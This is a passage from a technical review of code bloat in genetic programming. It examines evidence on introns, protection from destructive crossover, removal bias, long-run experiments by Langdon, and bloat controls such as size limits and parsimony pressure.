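| 10 per program | 35% | 60% | 72% |
| Each node with probability 1/60 | 60% | 60% | None |

If protection causes growth, programs should grow faster as the fixed number of mutations rises. Soule and Heckendorn found this on all four problems. The mutations never change a program's size, so they cannot have lengthened the programs directly. They also remove no branches, so removal bias cannot explain the difference. Selection must have favoured longer programs more strongly when there was more damage to avoid.

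The result carries over to ordinary crossover, which likewise makes one cut however long the program is.

The growth could also come from stronger selection. Additional mutations ruin more offspring, so selection rejects more programs, and Tackett's early generations showed faster growth under stronger selection. A per-node mutation rate is the natural control, because it can ruin as many offspring without favouring any length. The agent simulation described earlier compared per-node and per-program mutation in linear programs, and longer programs had an advantage only when mutation could occur once per program. That simulation differs from an ordinary GP run in many ways, but it supports the protective explanation.

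The experiment shows less clearly what kind of code provides the protection. Luke's depth model also predicts faster growth with more mutations, because large trees have more deep nodes, where changes do less harm even to working code. The result supports the broad idea that long programs lose fewer offspring to a fixed number of changes, but it does not show that inviable code provides all of this protection.

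### The branch removed matters more than the branch inserted

Soule and Heckendorn also carried out 250,000 test crossovers at each of six generations and compared the sizes of the exchanged branches with the resulting change in fitness. Removing a larger branch usually did more harm, but the size of the inserted branch made much less difference.

Removal bias predicts this asymmetry, because a harmless replacement must remove a branch small enough to lie within inviable code but can insert a branch of any size.

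Soule and Heckendorn use "drift" for the explanation that long programs are more abundant, and it does not obviously predict this result. If offspring survive more often simply because there are more long programs than short ones, the size of the whole offspring should matter. Inserting ten more nodes should help about as much as removing ten fewer, since either leaves the offspring ten nodes longer. The test crossovers count against this simple version. They do not rule out a version in which the search reaches longer equivalent programs mainly through small removals, which would be hard to distinguish from removal bias.

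The data also fit Luke's model, in which small removals are safer because they happen deep in the tree. Igel and Chellapilla had found on three common test problems that, for some effects on offspring fitness, the location of a change can matter as much as the choice of operator. Depth and branch size are closely linked in a bushy tree, where every leaf is far from the root, but in a lopsided tree a leaf may be directly beneath the root. Depth is the better predictor if replacing such a leaf is as harmful as other changes at that depth, while size is the better predictor if replacing it is as harmless as replacing any other leaf.

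Another test compares trees of different shapes. In his thesis, Soule found that sparse trees, which have a few long branches, grow faster than bushy ones. Removal bias may explain this. In the full 15-node tree used earlier, the average subtree has 3.27 nodes. If the same 15 nodes form a single long branch, with one leaf hanging from each function, the subtrees headed by functions have 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 nodes, and the other eight are leaves, so the average is 71/15, or 4.73 nodes. If the lowest three-node subtree is inviable in both trees, a harmless crossover removes an average of 1.67 nodes from either. The offspring therefore gains an average of 1.6 nodes in the bushy population and 3.1 in the sparse one.

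### Discarding damaged offspring

Padding gives a program no protective advantage if its damaged offspring never enter the population. Soule and Foster tested this with a crossover that kept an offspring only if it was strictly better than its parent, and otherwise kept the parent for the next generation. Code growth fell sharply under this rule.

This fits the protective argument, but the rule also discards every offspring that is exactly as good as its parent. Removal bias and the abundance of long programs both depend on such offspring to cause growth, so the experiment disabled several mechanisms at once.

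Soule therefore ran a more lenient version that kept offspring at least as good as their parents. Damaged offspring still could not enter the population, but offspring with harmless changes in size could. Programs grew substantially, although less than with standard crossover. Soule concluded that protection definitely causes growth but cannot explain all of it. He attributed the rest to removal bias, which his tests showed was large enough to account for it.

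Luke objected that these rules fill the population with copies of parents, so they may only delay growth. The objection is serious because the rules can greatly reduce the number of real crossovers. Suppose a system normally makes 90% of its offspring by crossover, and that 75% of crossovers do harm, 20% change nothing and 5% improve the program.

| Rule | Offspring that are new programs | Standard generations with as many new programs as 75 generations under the rule |
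|---|---|---|
| Standard crossover | 90% | 75 |
| Keep if equal or better | 22.5% | 19 |
| Keep only if better | 4.5% | 4 |

By this count, a run under the strict rule has gone through only four generations when a standard run ends, which is too few to expect much bloat.

Average fitness rose faster under the strict rule than with standard crossover, which suggests that the rule did not slow evolution. But as in Nordin and Banzhaf's run, a better average may only mean that the population contains fewer damaged offspring. Comparing program lengths after equal numbers of accepted crossovers would be fairer. Without that comparison, the reduced growth is weaker evidence for protection than the mutation experiment, which increases the damage without changing crossover.

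### Keeping crossover out of inviable code

To test the protective role of introns, Luke removed their ability to absorb crossover cuts. Trees could still contain inviable code, but the system marked it and prevented crossover from choosing a point inside it.

In the earlier example of effective fitness, program B (fitness 9, 300 nodes) spread faster than program A (fitness 10, 40 nodes) because of its padding. If all the padding is inviable and crossover must avoid it, every cut hits working code in both programs, and the ratio C_e/C_a in the equation becomes 1:

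- Program A: 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8
- Program B: 9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.52

A now spreads faster than B. If inviable padding was the main reason for growth, marking it should have slowed growth considerably.

Luke found instead that the trees grew even faster than before, although the amount of inviable code fell significantly, as expected. Other idle code, which was still open to crossover, made up for the loss.

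The result refutes the claim that trees grow only because inviable code absorbs harmful cuts. It also counts against removal bias in its original form, which depends on harmless cuts within inviable subtrees. The more general idea that small, deep changes are safer is still consistent with the result. Luke used data from these experiments to build his depth model.

Luke's experiment removed the clearest form of dilution, but a long program could still be safer than a short one in other ways. Code such as + (X − X) is idle but not inviable, so crossover could still cut it, and some of those cuts would do no harm. Crossover could also cut working code near the bottom of a tall tree with little harm.

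Marking also increases the share of offspring that come from cuts in viable code, which is the opposite of the side effect Luke had objected to in Soule's experiments. If 40% of cuts would normally land in inviable code, then 54% of offspring in a standard run with 90% crossover come from a cut in viable code. With marking, 90% do. Any source of growth that depends on these cuts gets more opportunities per generation, which could hide a real loss of protection. So the faster growth shows that inviable code is not necessary for bloat, but it does not show that inviable code contributes nothing to bloat in an ordinary run.

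Beadle and Johnson, in *Semantically Driven Crossover in Genetic Programming*, also point out that Luke controlled where crossover could cut, but not whether the inserted code would do anything in its new place. Working code from one parent can become idle in the other, for example if it lands in a branch whose condition is never true.

### Barring offspring that behave like their parents

Beadle and Johnson compared the behaviour of whole programs before and after crossover. Their programs computed Boolean functions, so they could reduce each one to a standard diagram that is the same for any two programs with the same behaviour. This let them detect every crossover that left behaviour unchanged, whatever kind of idle code was responsible.

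In normal runs, such crossovers made up over 20% of the total at first and over 40% after the tenth generation. Beadle and Johnson tried two ways of excluding the resulting offspring. One replaced the offspring with a parent, and the other discarded the offspring and tried again with newly chosen parents.

They tested both methods on two problems with 500 programs, 50 generations and 100 runs. In the multiplexer problem, two inputs determine which of the other four the program must return. In the parity problem, the program must determine whether an even number of its five inputs are true.

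| Problem | Crossover | Average depth | Runs with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | Standard | 14.1 | 48% |
| Multiplexer | Parent replaces unchanged offspring | 8.1 | 44% |
| Multiplexer | Retry until behaviour changes | 9.3 | 85% |
| Parity | Standard | 14.9 | 4% |
| Parity | Parent replaces unchanged offspring | 10.7 | 1% |
| Parity | Retry until behaviour changes | 12.0 | 5% |

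The first method separates the explanations better. When crossover lands in padding, a copy of the parent goes into the next generation, so padding still protects the working code as it would in a standard run. But the method prevents changes in length that leave behaviour the same, and the explanations based on removal bias and the abundance of long programs both rely on such changes. Trees became much shallower, so these changes must account for much of ordinary growth, and protection alone did not make up for their absence.

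Luke's objection about copied parents applies here too. The second method, retrying, helps to judge how much it matters because it keeps up the number of real crossovers. With retrying, the trees became somewhat deeper, going from 8.1 to 9.3 levels on one problem and from 10.7 to 12.0 on the other, but they were still much shallower than in the standard runs. However, retrying introduces a new bias against heavily padded parents. If 90% of a parent's crossovers change nothing, the system discards nine out of ten of its attempts to reproduce. This penalty may explain some of the difference from the standard runs.

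Depth is also an imperfect measure of size, since a tree can gain nodes without getting deeper. The system limited trees to a depth of 17, and the standard runs were already close to that limit, so they might have bloated more without it.

Beadle and Johnson took the smaller trees as evidence that introns contribute at least partly to bloat. They were more doubtful about protection, because their best method prevented introns from forming and still produced higher top scores. That result counts against the idea that GP needs introns to succeed, but not against protection as an explanation of bloat, because introns can spread by reducing losses from crossover while also slowing the search for a better program.

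### Code that is almost idle

Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, studied introns in trees by adding some deliberately. These *explicitly defined introns* are code designed to do nothing, which makes them easier to follow than idle code that evolves by chance. Harries and Smith then disabled different forms of intron behaviour one after another. Introns did cause growth, but removing them slowed growth without stopping it.

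Some of the growth that remains after such a removal may still be protective, because code with a tiny effect can protect a program nearly as well as an intron. Suppose a program adds 0.001 × X to its result, and its score is the total error over 21 fitness cases. If crossover replaces an X that returns 1 with one that returns 2, each output changes by 0.001 and the total error by at most 0.021. When the programs in a tournament differ by whole units of error, this change doesn't affect which one wins. Crossover can therefore replace X almost as safely as code multiplied by zero, but a test for code with no effect will count X as working code.

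Like the 1/X term described earlier, such code is vulnerable to an extreme replacement. Its protection also weakens as the population improves, since an error of 0.021 matters when the best programs differ by 0.01. Even so, an experiment that removes only strict introns will underestimate how much growth comes from protection in general.

This also helps explain why Luke's trees kept growing without inviable code, since the search had substitutes for it. Programs can also grow, though quite slowly, through code that significantly affects fitness.

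### Both effects in a model without programs

Trees and instruction lists each bring complications, such as the link between depth and branch size. A simulation can avoid these by leaving out program structure. In one such model, the predictions of both the protective explanation and the explanation based on the abundance of long programs held.

A small calculation shows how the two effects can add up. Suppose every program consists only of 30 units of working code and some neutral units. Half the population has 30 neutral units and half has 60. Mutation changes one unit at random in each offspring and ruins the offspring if that unit is working code. The shorter programs then escape damage 50% of the time and the longer ones 67% of the time. Protection therefore raises the average number of neutral units from 45 among the parents to 47.1 among the intact offspring.

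Now suppose that a change to neutral code also alters its length. If longer versions are twice as common as shorter ones, the code gains a unit two times out of three and loses one otherwise, which adds another third of a unit on average. This second effect would occur even if every parent had the same length. Protection would have no effect on length in that case, because it depends on differences in length between parents.

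The sizes of the two effects depend entirely on the assumed numbers, so a model like this can't show which one dominates in a real run. It does show that evidence for one effect is not evidence against the other.

### Neutral changes in linear programs

Tree-based experiments cannot show what happens in linear GP, where programs have no root and no subtrees to replace. In *Neutral Variations Cause Bloat in Linear GP*, Brameier and Banzhaf (2003) evolved linear programs without crossover, using only mutations that changed a program's structure by the smallest possible step.

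It had long been clear that a program full of introns will undergo many *neutral variations*, meaning changes that leave its fitness the same. Brameier and Banzhaf asked whether neutral variations also create introns. They found that they do, and that variations which alter fitness have considerably less influence on the growth of introns.

This result is partly a consequence of the experiment's design, so it is weaker evidence than it appears against protection, which explains growth by the harm that other variations do. Smallest-step mutation is much less disruptive than crossover, which can replace a long stretch of a program at once, so padding had less damage to prevent. Small steps also limit removal bias, which requires inserted pieces to be larger than the removed ones. With both effects reduced, introns could still accumulate because keeping a harmless instruction does not lower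 a program's fitness.

Protection and neutral accumulation can also work in sequence. A neutral change must add an intron to the program before the intron can protect other code. If the variation operator is destructive, selection can then favour programs with more introns. Brameier and Banzhaf's result shows where the introns come from, and Soule and Heckendorn's mutation experiment shows one reason they can spread afterwards.

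These runs solved two classification problems more successfully with neutral variations than without them. On the multiplexer, however, Beadle and Johnson's retry method, which excludes unchanged offspring, raised the share of perfect runs from 48% to 85%. Whether neutral changes help the search evidently depends on the system and the problem, and is a separate question from whether they lengthen programs.

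### Programs without parents

Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, went further and removed inheritance between individual programs. Their system has no crossover and carries only a *grammar*, a set of weighted rules for building programs, from one generation to the next. One rule might turn an unfinished expression into a sum of two further expressions, and another might end it with a variable. The system uses rules with higher weights more often.

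In each generation, the system builds 500 new programs from the weighted rules and scores them. It then multiplies a rule's weight by 1.001 for each of the two best programs that used the rule, and divides it by 1.001 for each of the two worst that did. Small random changes to the weights keep the search from settling too early. In the better of two versions, every level of the tree has its own set of weights, so a rule can be common near the root and rare near the leaves.

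Ratle and Sebag used this system to test whether introns are useful in themselves. If they are, the system should either evolve them without crossover or produce worse results because it lacks them.

The task was to find a law of materials science. A spring and a damper (a part that resists motion) sit side by side, and a constant force F stretches both. The displacement at time t is

u(t) = (F/K) × (1 − e^(−Kt/C))

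where K is the stiffness of the spring and C the resistance of the damper. The grammar allowed only expressions with consistent physical units, so a program could not add a time to a mass. Ratle and Sebag compared the system with standard GP over 20 runs of each, and stopped every run after two million program evaluations.

In standard GP, average size dropped in the first few generations and later rose exponentially until the end of the run, while in the grammar system it stayed almost constant. The grammar system with separate weights for each level found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs, while standard GP never found it. In most other runs, the grammar system settled on a formula without the exponential that still fitted the examples closely, including new ones. Introns were evidently not necessary for successful search on this problem.

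A rule's weight could grow about 3,000-fold if the rule appeared in both of the best programs and neither of the worst in all 4,000 generations. So if longer programs had kept an advantage, the rules that extend expressions could have become much more common. The system limited tree depth, but average size did not climb towards a limit as it does in a bloating population.

Ratle and Sebag suggest that intron growth may be a side effect of crossover. Their comparison cannot isolate crossover, because the two systems also differed in population size, in the use of physical units and in how they stored what they had learned. Programs also bloat under mutation alone, as runs by Langdon and Poli and by Brameier and Banzhaf show. The lack of direct inheritance in the grammar system is a more likely explanation. A long program there does not pass its padding to an offspring, and no operator cuts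 into a program that already works. Padding therefore cannot protect offspring, and a chance increase in length lasts only one generation unless it shifts the grammar's rules.

### The place of protection among the causes

Protection causes growth when each offspring suffers a limited number of mostly harmful changes and inherits most of its parent's introns. Soule and Heckendorn's mutation runs are the best evidence, because the added mutations increased the harm without themselves changing program length, and programs grew faster on every problem tested.

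Protection is not the only cause of code growth. Programs still grew when damaged offspring were kept out of the population, and they grew much less when neutral changes in length were kept out, even though padding still protected them. Growth also does not require protection by inviable code, since Luke's trees grew faster after crossover could no longer cut into such code. In Dignum and Poli's experiment, programs grew even though protection could play no part.

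None of these experiments reliably measures how much of the growth in an ordinary run is due to protection. Each intervention that weakened protection also changed the number of effective crossovers or left code with almost no effect that could provide protection instead. The share probably varies with the operator, because protection can help much more when one cut can destroy most of a program than when each mutation alters a single instruction.

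## What protected programs become over long runs

Most of the experiments that distinguish between the explanations for bloat stopped after 50 to 75 generations, while programs were still growing fast. William Langdon has run GP for thousands of generations to see what the growth leads to.

His 2017 runs used the six-input multiplexer problem. All 64 combinations of the six true-or-false inputs served as fitness cases, so a perfect score was 64. The functions were AND, OR, NAND (false only when both inputs are true) and NOR (true only when both are false). Subtree crossover produced every offspring, without mutation. In the main runs, 500 programs evolved for up to 10,000 generations, or until a tree reached a million nodes. Ten further runs had no size limit and lasted 100,000 generations, but each had only 50 programs, and only two of the runs solved the problem.

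### A small core and its shield

Langdon found that 111 of the 15,495 nodes in a typical program at generation 400 affected its output. In a program from 100 generations later, 141 of 16,831 did. The working parts of the two programs looked much alike, and both were clustered around the root. By generation 4,000, programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet the working code of the whole population occupied only 721 positions in the tree. Nearly every program had the same 82 working nodes.

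The core did not keep shrinking, although one might expect it to from Nordin and Banzhaf's argument about compression. In one run it averaged 497 nodes, even though 111 are evidently enough for a perfect score. Their equation can explain this. In a tree of 100,000 nodes, cutting the working code from 497 nodes to 111 would save fewer than 0.4% of the offspring, so there is almost no pressure left to shorten it.

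The simplest inviable code, such as X in 0 AND X, was too scarce to explain why crossover so rarely did harm. Much of the remaining protection came from *constants*, meaning subtrees that return the same value on every fitness case. For example, (a OR b) OR (a NAND b) is true whatever a and b are. Crossover can replace any one of its four leaves with any subtree without changing the result, but replacing a whole half, such as a OR b, can change it. Large evolved constants surrounded the core, each at the head of a mass of code with no effect on the output.

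Langdon measured how well this shield worked in one run, over 500 generations starting when every program first had a perfect score. In 99.6% of offspring, crossover changed only code beneath a constant, and an average of 1.9 of these offspring per generation were damaged. Of the other 0.4%, about two offspring per generation, an average of 0.8 were damaged. Crossover therefore did harm about 0.4% of the time when it changed only code beneath a constant, and about 40% of the time otherwise.

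Langdon looked for spare copies of a complete solution, which could also have protected a program's descendants, and found that they did not spread. For thousands of generations, the average program contained almost exactly one subtree with a perfect score.

### When selection has nothing to choose between

In the same run, all 500 programs had a perfect score for the first time in generation 312. From then on, a third of generations contained no damaged program at all, 28% contained one and 18% contained two. Producing 500 offspring takes 1,000 tournaments, each among seven programs. If the population has a single damaged member, the expected number of tournaments that include it is

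1,000 × (1 − (499/500)⁷) ≈ 14

In the other 986 tournaments, all seven programs have the same score, so the winner is random. If no program is damaged, every tournament has a random winner. The expected change in mean size is then zero by the size equation, and mean size drifts up and down.

Losing the few damaged offspring still pushed average program size up, because they tended to be small. Langdon examined 6,695 damaged offspring of perfect parents, and in 90% of cases the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average. Crossover alone would leave about two thirds of programs below average size, so the excess is smaller than it looks. The damaging crossovers also removed more code than they added, as removal bias predicts, but this effect was minor compared with the difference between large and small parents. Growth at this late stage therefore came mainly from long parents losing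 fewer offspring, as the protective account requires. Under Luke's depth model, large parents are also safer, and these figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Langdon derived a rough limit to bloat from the same reasoning. If M programs each have C working nodes out of S, and every offspring comes from crossover, about M × C/S cuts per generation hit working code. This falls below one when

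S > M × C

With 500 programs and a core of 497 nodes, the limit is 248,500 nodes. For the populations of 50, he expected about 25,000. The median of the average tree size in those runs was fairly close, at 42,507, but the largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end of each run, the average size had fallen to at most 6% of that run's largest tree. Tree size therefore tends to wander around the limit rather than stay below it. Large trees drift in size because selection doesn't favor any of them over the others. If they shrink enough, crossover starts hitting the core again and selection makes them larger.

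Growth is harder to stop when scores are continuous. A multiplexer program has only 65 possible scores, so ties are common, whereas two programs that fit a curve tie only if their errors are exactly equal. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved approximations to x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² on 48 test points. In one run with 500 programs, every program had the same fitness in 30% of generations. After the last improvement, generations averaged only 0.38 damaged offspring, but this was enough to double the average program size over the remaining 2,819 generations.

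The longest runs used populations of just 48 programs. Four of the eleven runs reached a million generations, and the other seven ran out of memory. Crossover produced trees of almost 400 million nodes. None of these populations solved the problem, so they may be a poor guide to successful searches. One population never bloated and settled within a few generations on a small tree, which crossover kept reproducing for all million generations.

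### Errors that never reach the output

Even when a cut changes a value the program computes, the change can disappear before it reaches the output. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured how often this happens.

He evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers and took one program from each of ten runs after 1,000 generations. The programs had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five were perfect. For every node and every test case, he replaced the value the node returned with a random 32-bit integer and let the rest of the calculation continue. The programs had 487,186 nodes in total, so the 20 test cases gave 9,743,720 injections.

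Langdon reports that 99.7% of test outputs did not change. His results for the individual trees support the slightly stronger claim that the random values changed none of the 20 outputs at about 99.7% of nodes. The largest trees dominate this total. The share of nodes where no output changed was 92.5% in the smallest tree and 99.97% in the most robust.

This is called *failed disruption propagation*. Almost every function discards information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so the rest of the tree receives the same input either way. If a disturbed calculation still produces its original value, everything above it is unchanged too. In the Fibonacci trees, each additional level stopped between 18% and 28% of the disturbances that reached it. Most of the disturbances that reached the output started within nine levels of the root, and none started more than 31 levels down.

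Adding 1 to a node's value had nearly the same effect as replacing it with a random number, because disturbances usually stopped at one of two places where their size made no difference. One was a multiplication by zero. The other was a function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier test case and returns a fallback value if that case does not exist. Requests for case 500, case 501 and case two billion all return the fallback value if none of those cases exists.

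Failed propagation overlaps with dilution, because most of the harmless nodes in these trees must be introns. But dilution works only when cuts fall on idle nodes, whereas failed propagation needs only depth and also protects working code. A node whose value matters on one test case out of 20 is an exon, yet a disturbance there usually vanishes on the other 19. This is close to an assumption in Luke's model, and Langdon's decay rates quantify it, at least for one set of functions. But Langdon measured trees that had already bloated, so his results cannot show whether selection favoured depth because of this robustness.

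### The cost to further improvement

Introns that protect working code from damage also make improvements rarer. The program from generation 400 had working code in 0.7% of its nodes, so in a population of 500 such programs, fewer than four crossovers per generation would hit working code. If one in a thousand of those hits improved a program, an improvement would appear about every 280 generations, compared with every two generations if the programs had no introns.

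In *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, Langdon (2022) suggests that failed propagation may be why evolution stagnates. When the effect of a change disappears inside the program, selection has no signal to use, and the search becomes a random walk. More test cases help only a little. Suppose a single test exposes a change at depth d with probability e^(−d/4), which is within the range he measured. Then n independent tests expose the change about once on average at a depth of 4 × ln n, which is about 12 levels for 20 tests and 21 levels for 200. The real gain would be smaller because the Fibonacci tests all behaved much alike.

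Changes near the root do reach the output, but they usually ruin the program, so selection discards them and the population keeps whatever it settled on early. The 82 shared nodes in the multiplexer run are an example. On the MAX test problem, subtree crossover can rarely replace the function that the population first settles on at the root. A bloated program thus has a core where changes are usually harmful and a periphery where they have no effect, an extreme form of the conservative code that Altenberg predicted.

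Such programs can still improve unless, like the multiplexer programs, they already have perfect scores. On the polynomial, most runs with 4,000 programs found more than a thousand successively better solutions, though the rate fell over time. In one of the smallest populations, an improvement appeared in a tree of 13 million nodes in generation 752,071 and spread to all 48 programs within four generations. Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, later evolved programs with more than two billion instructions and 20,000 levels. They still saw innovation, but concluded that depth limits it.

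Linear programs, which have no root, also combine robustness with improvement late in a run. In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved lists of up to 4 million instructions to predict a chaotic time series. The runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and typically found hundreds of improvements in their later stages. In a longer account, *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) reports that long, fit programs usually withstood both crossover and mutation, even though almost none of their instructions lost information and they mostly moved it between registers. This complicates the explanation drawn from trees, where deep code is safe because nearly every level loses information.

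Langdon (2021), in *Evolving Open Complexity*, proposes avoiding depth by placing many shallow programs side by side, with gaps between them through which data can travel without much processing. His illustration has 1,300 programs with an average height of about nine levels, which is shallow enough for many changes to show. Moving all crossover points close to the root of a deep program would also make changes visible again, but the program would then carry a large amount of code that could never adapt.

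### Survival of the flattest

The robust programs discussed so far have mostly been as good as their rivals, but if variation is destructive enough, robust programs can win even when they are worse. Piszcz and Soule saw this when large programs displaced perfect small ones. The best-known demonstration comes from *digital organisms*, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer.

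In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two types in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the faster type always won at low rates and the slower type always won once the rate was high enough.

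The usual picture is a landscape in which height stands for the rate of copying. The faster type sits on a high, narrow peak, and most mutations throw its offspring down the sides. The slower type sits on a lower but broader one, where a mutant is often nearly as good as its parent. Suppose the fast type copies itself 1.5 times as often, but 90% of mutations kill its offspring, against 50% for the slow type. With an average of U mutations per offspring, scattered at random, the two types grow in proportion to

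1.5 × e^(−0.9U) and e^(−0.5U)

The slow type wins when U is greater than about 1. This is effective fitness again, with robustness in place of padding.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats the case in which mutations vary in size, and a mutant's fitness depends on how far it lands from the top. Each peak has a height f₀ and a width s, mutation moves offspring a random distance with standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and both the peak and the mutations have a bell-curve shape. It follows that the population spreads out around the peak with a variance v that satisfies v² = σ²(v + s²), and that its average fitness is

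f₀ × (1 + v/s²)^(−d/2)

In an example with ten directions, a tall peak has height 1.5 and width 3, and a low one has height 1 and width 10. When σ is 0.1, the population on the tall peak has an average fitness of 1.27 and the one on the low peak 0.95. When σ is 1, the averages are 0.29 and 0.61, so the population on the low peak has about twice the fitness and outcompetes the other.

Digital organisms can become robust by reorganising their working code. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that as genomes adapted to a high mutation rate, the average harm from a single mutation fell, until in many cases up to 30% of mutations had no effect. They interpret the change as a recoding that separated vital sections of the genome from one another. The 30% figure is far below the 99% or more in Langdon's trees, but padding gives no protection when each instruction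 mutates at a fixed rate.

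## Removing introns and charging programs for length

If introns help a search by protecting useful code, removing them should make the search do worse. GP practitioners have run versions of this test for decades, usually to get shorter programs, by deleting idle code, capping program size, penalising length and redesigning crossover. Their results bear mainly on whether introns help the search, not on why introns spread.

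### Protection without padding

At a 1995 workshop, Nordin and colleagues presented a way to protect code from crossover without adding idle instructions. Their version of explicitly defined introns stores numbers between a program's instructions. The computer ignores these numbers when it runs the program, but they change how likely crossover is to cut at each point.

Suppose a program has four instructions, so crossover can cut in three gaps. Each gap has a number, and the chance of a cut there is proportional to that number. If the numbers are 1, 18 and 1, 90% of cuts fall in the middle gap, so the first two instructions usually stay together, and so do the last two. With equal numbers, only a third of cuts would fall in the middle gap. The program would need 17 idle instructions in the middle to get the same 90% from ordinary padding.

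This example shows what Nordin and colleagues call structural protection, which keeps good blocks of code whole. They distinguish it from global protection, which shields almost the entire program. A large number just outside the working code would provide global protection, because most cuts would then miss the working code.

Nordin and colleagues found that the markers could improve fitness, performance on new data and computing time. In some situations, markers and natural introns together gave better results than natural introns alone. The markers also partly replaced natural introns, as the protective account predicts, because a program already protected by markers gains less from introns. It is less clear why markers would replace introns if introns were only a by-product of growth. But markers also change which pieces of code crossover exchanges, and this could affect growth in other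 ways.

*Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) surveys earlier work and reports that explicitly defined introns generally gave good results in linear GP but usually made the search worse in tree GP.

Andre and Teller (1996), in *A Study in Program Response and the Negative Effects of Introns*, also concluded that adding introns to trees, or even making them easier to form, can seriously degrade the search. This contradicted what earlier researchers had believed. Instead of using the value at a tree's root as its answer, they read a particular memory cell when the program finished. Any branch that does not affect that cell is idle, so introns form easily. The new method helped on some problems but not on others.

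### Deleting introns during a run

Evidence on deleting introns is also mixed. Ratle and Sebag cite earlier work in which pruning introns every generation significantly lowered performance, and say this is supposedly because introns protect against crossover. Silva notes that removing redundant code during a run can cause premature convergence, in which the population settles too early on one kind of program. But in grammatical evolution, which uses a list of numbers to choose the grammar rules that build a program, discarding unused numbers made runs faster and crossover more productive.

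The effective fitness equation suggests why pruning could help or hurt. Suppose a program has 30 working nodes and 270 inviable ones. As before, 90% of offspring come from crossover, and 80% of cuts that hit working code do harm. Assume that one in a thousand cuts that hit working code improves the program, and that parents are chosen in tournaments of three. A new best program then wins about three tournaments per generation.

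| | With padding | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts that hit working code | 10% | 100% |
| Offspring damaged | 7.2% | 72% |
| Intact copies of a new best program per generation | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| Improvements per generation among 500 such programs | 0.045 | 0.45 |

The pruned population finds improvements ten times as often but tends to lose them, because a new best program leaves fewer than one intact copy on average. Copying the best program unchanged into each new generation would prevent most of these losses. The effect of pruning may therefore depend on whether the system copies its best program this way.

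Performance may fall after pruning for reasons other than the loss of protection. Pruning removes idle code that a later change could have put to use. It also makes programs identical if they differed only in their introns, and this loss of variety could cause premature convergence even if introns protected nothing.

Banzhaf and colleagues thought that introns may help in the early and middle stages of a run by protecting good blocks of code, but that their exponential growth near the end is probably harmful, because the run then almost always stagnates. If so, removing introns should do the most harm early and the most good late.

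### Limits on size and depth

The simplest way to control bloat is to cap the size or depth of programs. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding a margin of, for example, 50% to 200%. For x² + x + 1, which needs seven nodes, the cap would be roughly 10 to 21 nodes. On a real problem the smallest solution is usually unknown, so finding a good cap takes some trial and error.

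Many systems replace an oversized offspring with a copy of its parent, which favours parents close to the limit. Under this rule, depth limits tend to fill the population with bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while size limits tend to produce stringy trees close to the maximum size. To avoid copying parents, the system can give the oversized offspring a fitness of zero, or repeat the crossover with new cutting points or new parents.

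Silva developed a limit on tree depth that rises during the run. It starts no lower than the depth of the deepest tree in the first population. An offspring deeper than the limit may enter the population only if it is better than every program found so far, and the limit then rises to its depth. A tree is therefore rejected if padding makes it deeper than the limit without improving its score, even if the padding would protect its working code.

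If GP needed a lot of padding, this rule should hurt the search. Silva tested several versions on four problems and compared them with the traditional fixed depth limit. One of the versions based on depth ranked first wherever there were significant differences. It never did worse than the fixed limit and often did significantly better. GP evidently does not need unlimited padding on these problems, although the programs could still contain some introns, particularly in their shallower branches.

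Silva also tried limiting the total number of nodes in the whole population. The system accepted programs in order of fitness, offspring before parents, and skipped any that needed more nodes than were left. In many runs the population shrank to a few programs, usually a single small one. On an easy curve-fitting problem, this often happened after the search had found a solution, so it saved computing time. On a harder parity problem, the population tended to collapse before the search found a solution, leaving too little variety for it to continue.

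### A fixed penalty on length

*Parsimony pressure* reduces a program's fitness according to its size. In the usual version, a program x with fitness f(x) and size ℓ(x) gets the adjusted fitness

f(x) − c × ℓ(x)

where c is a constant called the parsimony coefficient. Selection uses the adjusted fitness, but the system still needs the original fitness to recognise a solution.

The penalty gives idle code a cost, which removes one premise of the protective argument. It does not make all padding disadvantageous, because some padding can still be worth its cost. Let p be the probability that an offspring undergoes crossover multiplied by the probability that a hit on working code does harm. For a program with C working nodes and total size S, effective fitness becomes

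(f − cS) × (1 − pC/S)

The first bracket falls as padding increases, while the second rises. Their product is greatest when

S = √(f × p × C / c)

The table below compares program A from the earlier examples, which has a fitness of 10 and 30 working nodes, with p = 0.72, to a tiny program that has one working node and a fitness of 4. In the table, each program has the amount of padding that suits it best.

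| Coefficient c | Best size for program A | Effective fitness of A | Effective fitness of the tiny program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,470 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 465 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 147 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

With the weakest penalty, A still benefits from padding until it has nearly 1,500 nodes. With the strongest, the tiny program spreads faster although its original fitness is less than half as high. The calculation includes only growth from protection, so a real run might need a stronger penalty to keep programs short.

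Poli and colleagues describe the same two failures in practice. If the coefficient is too small, programs still bloat wildly. If it is too large, fitness has little effect on the search, which converges on extremely small, useless programs. A good value depends on the problem, the available functions and other settings. A constant coefficient also only partly controls average size, because the relation between size and fitness changes during a run.

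### A penalty that changes every generation

*Covariant parsimony pressure* recalculates the coefficient in each generation:

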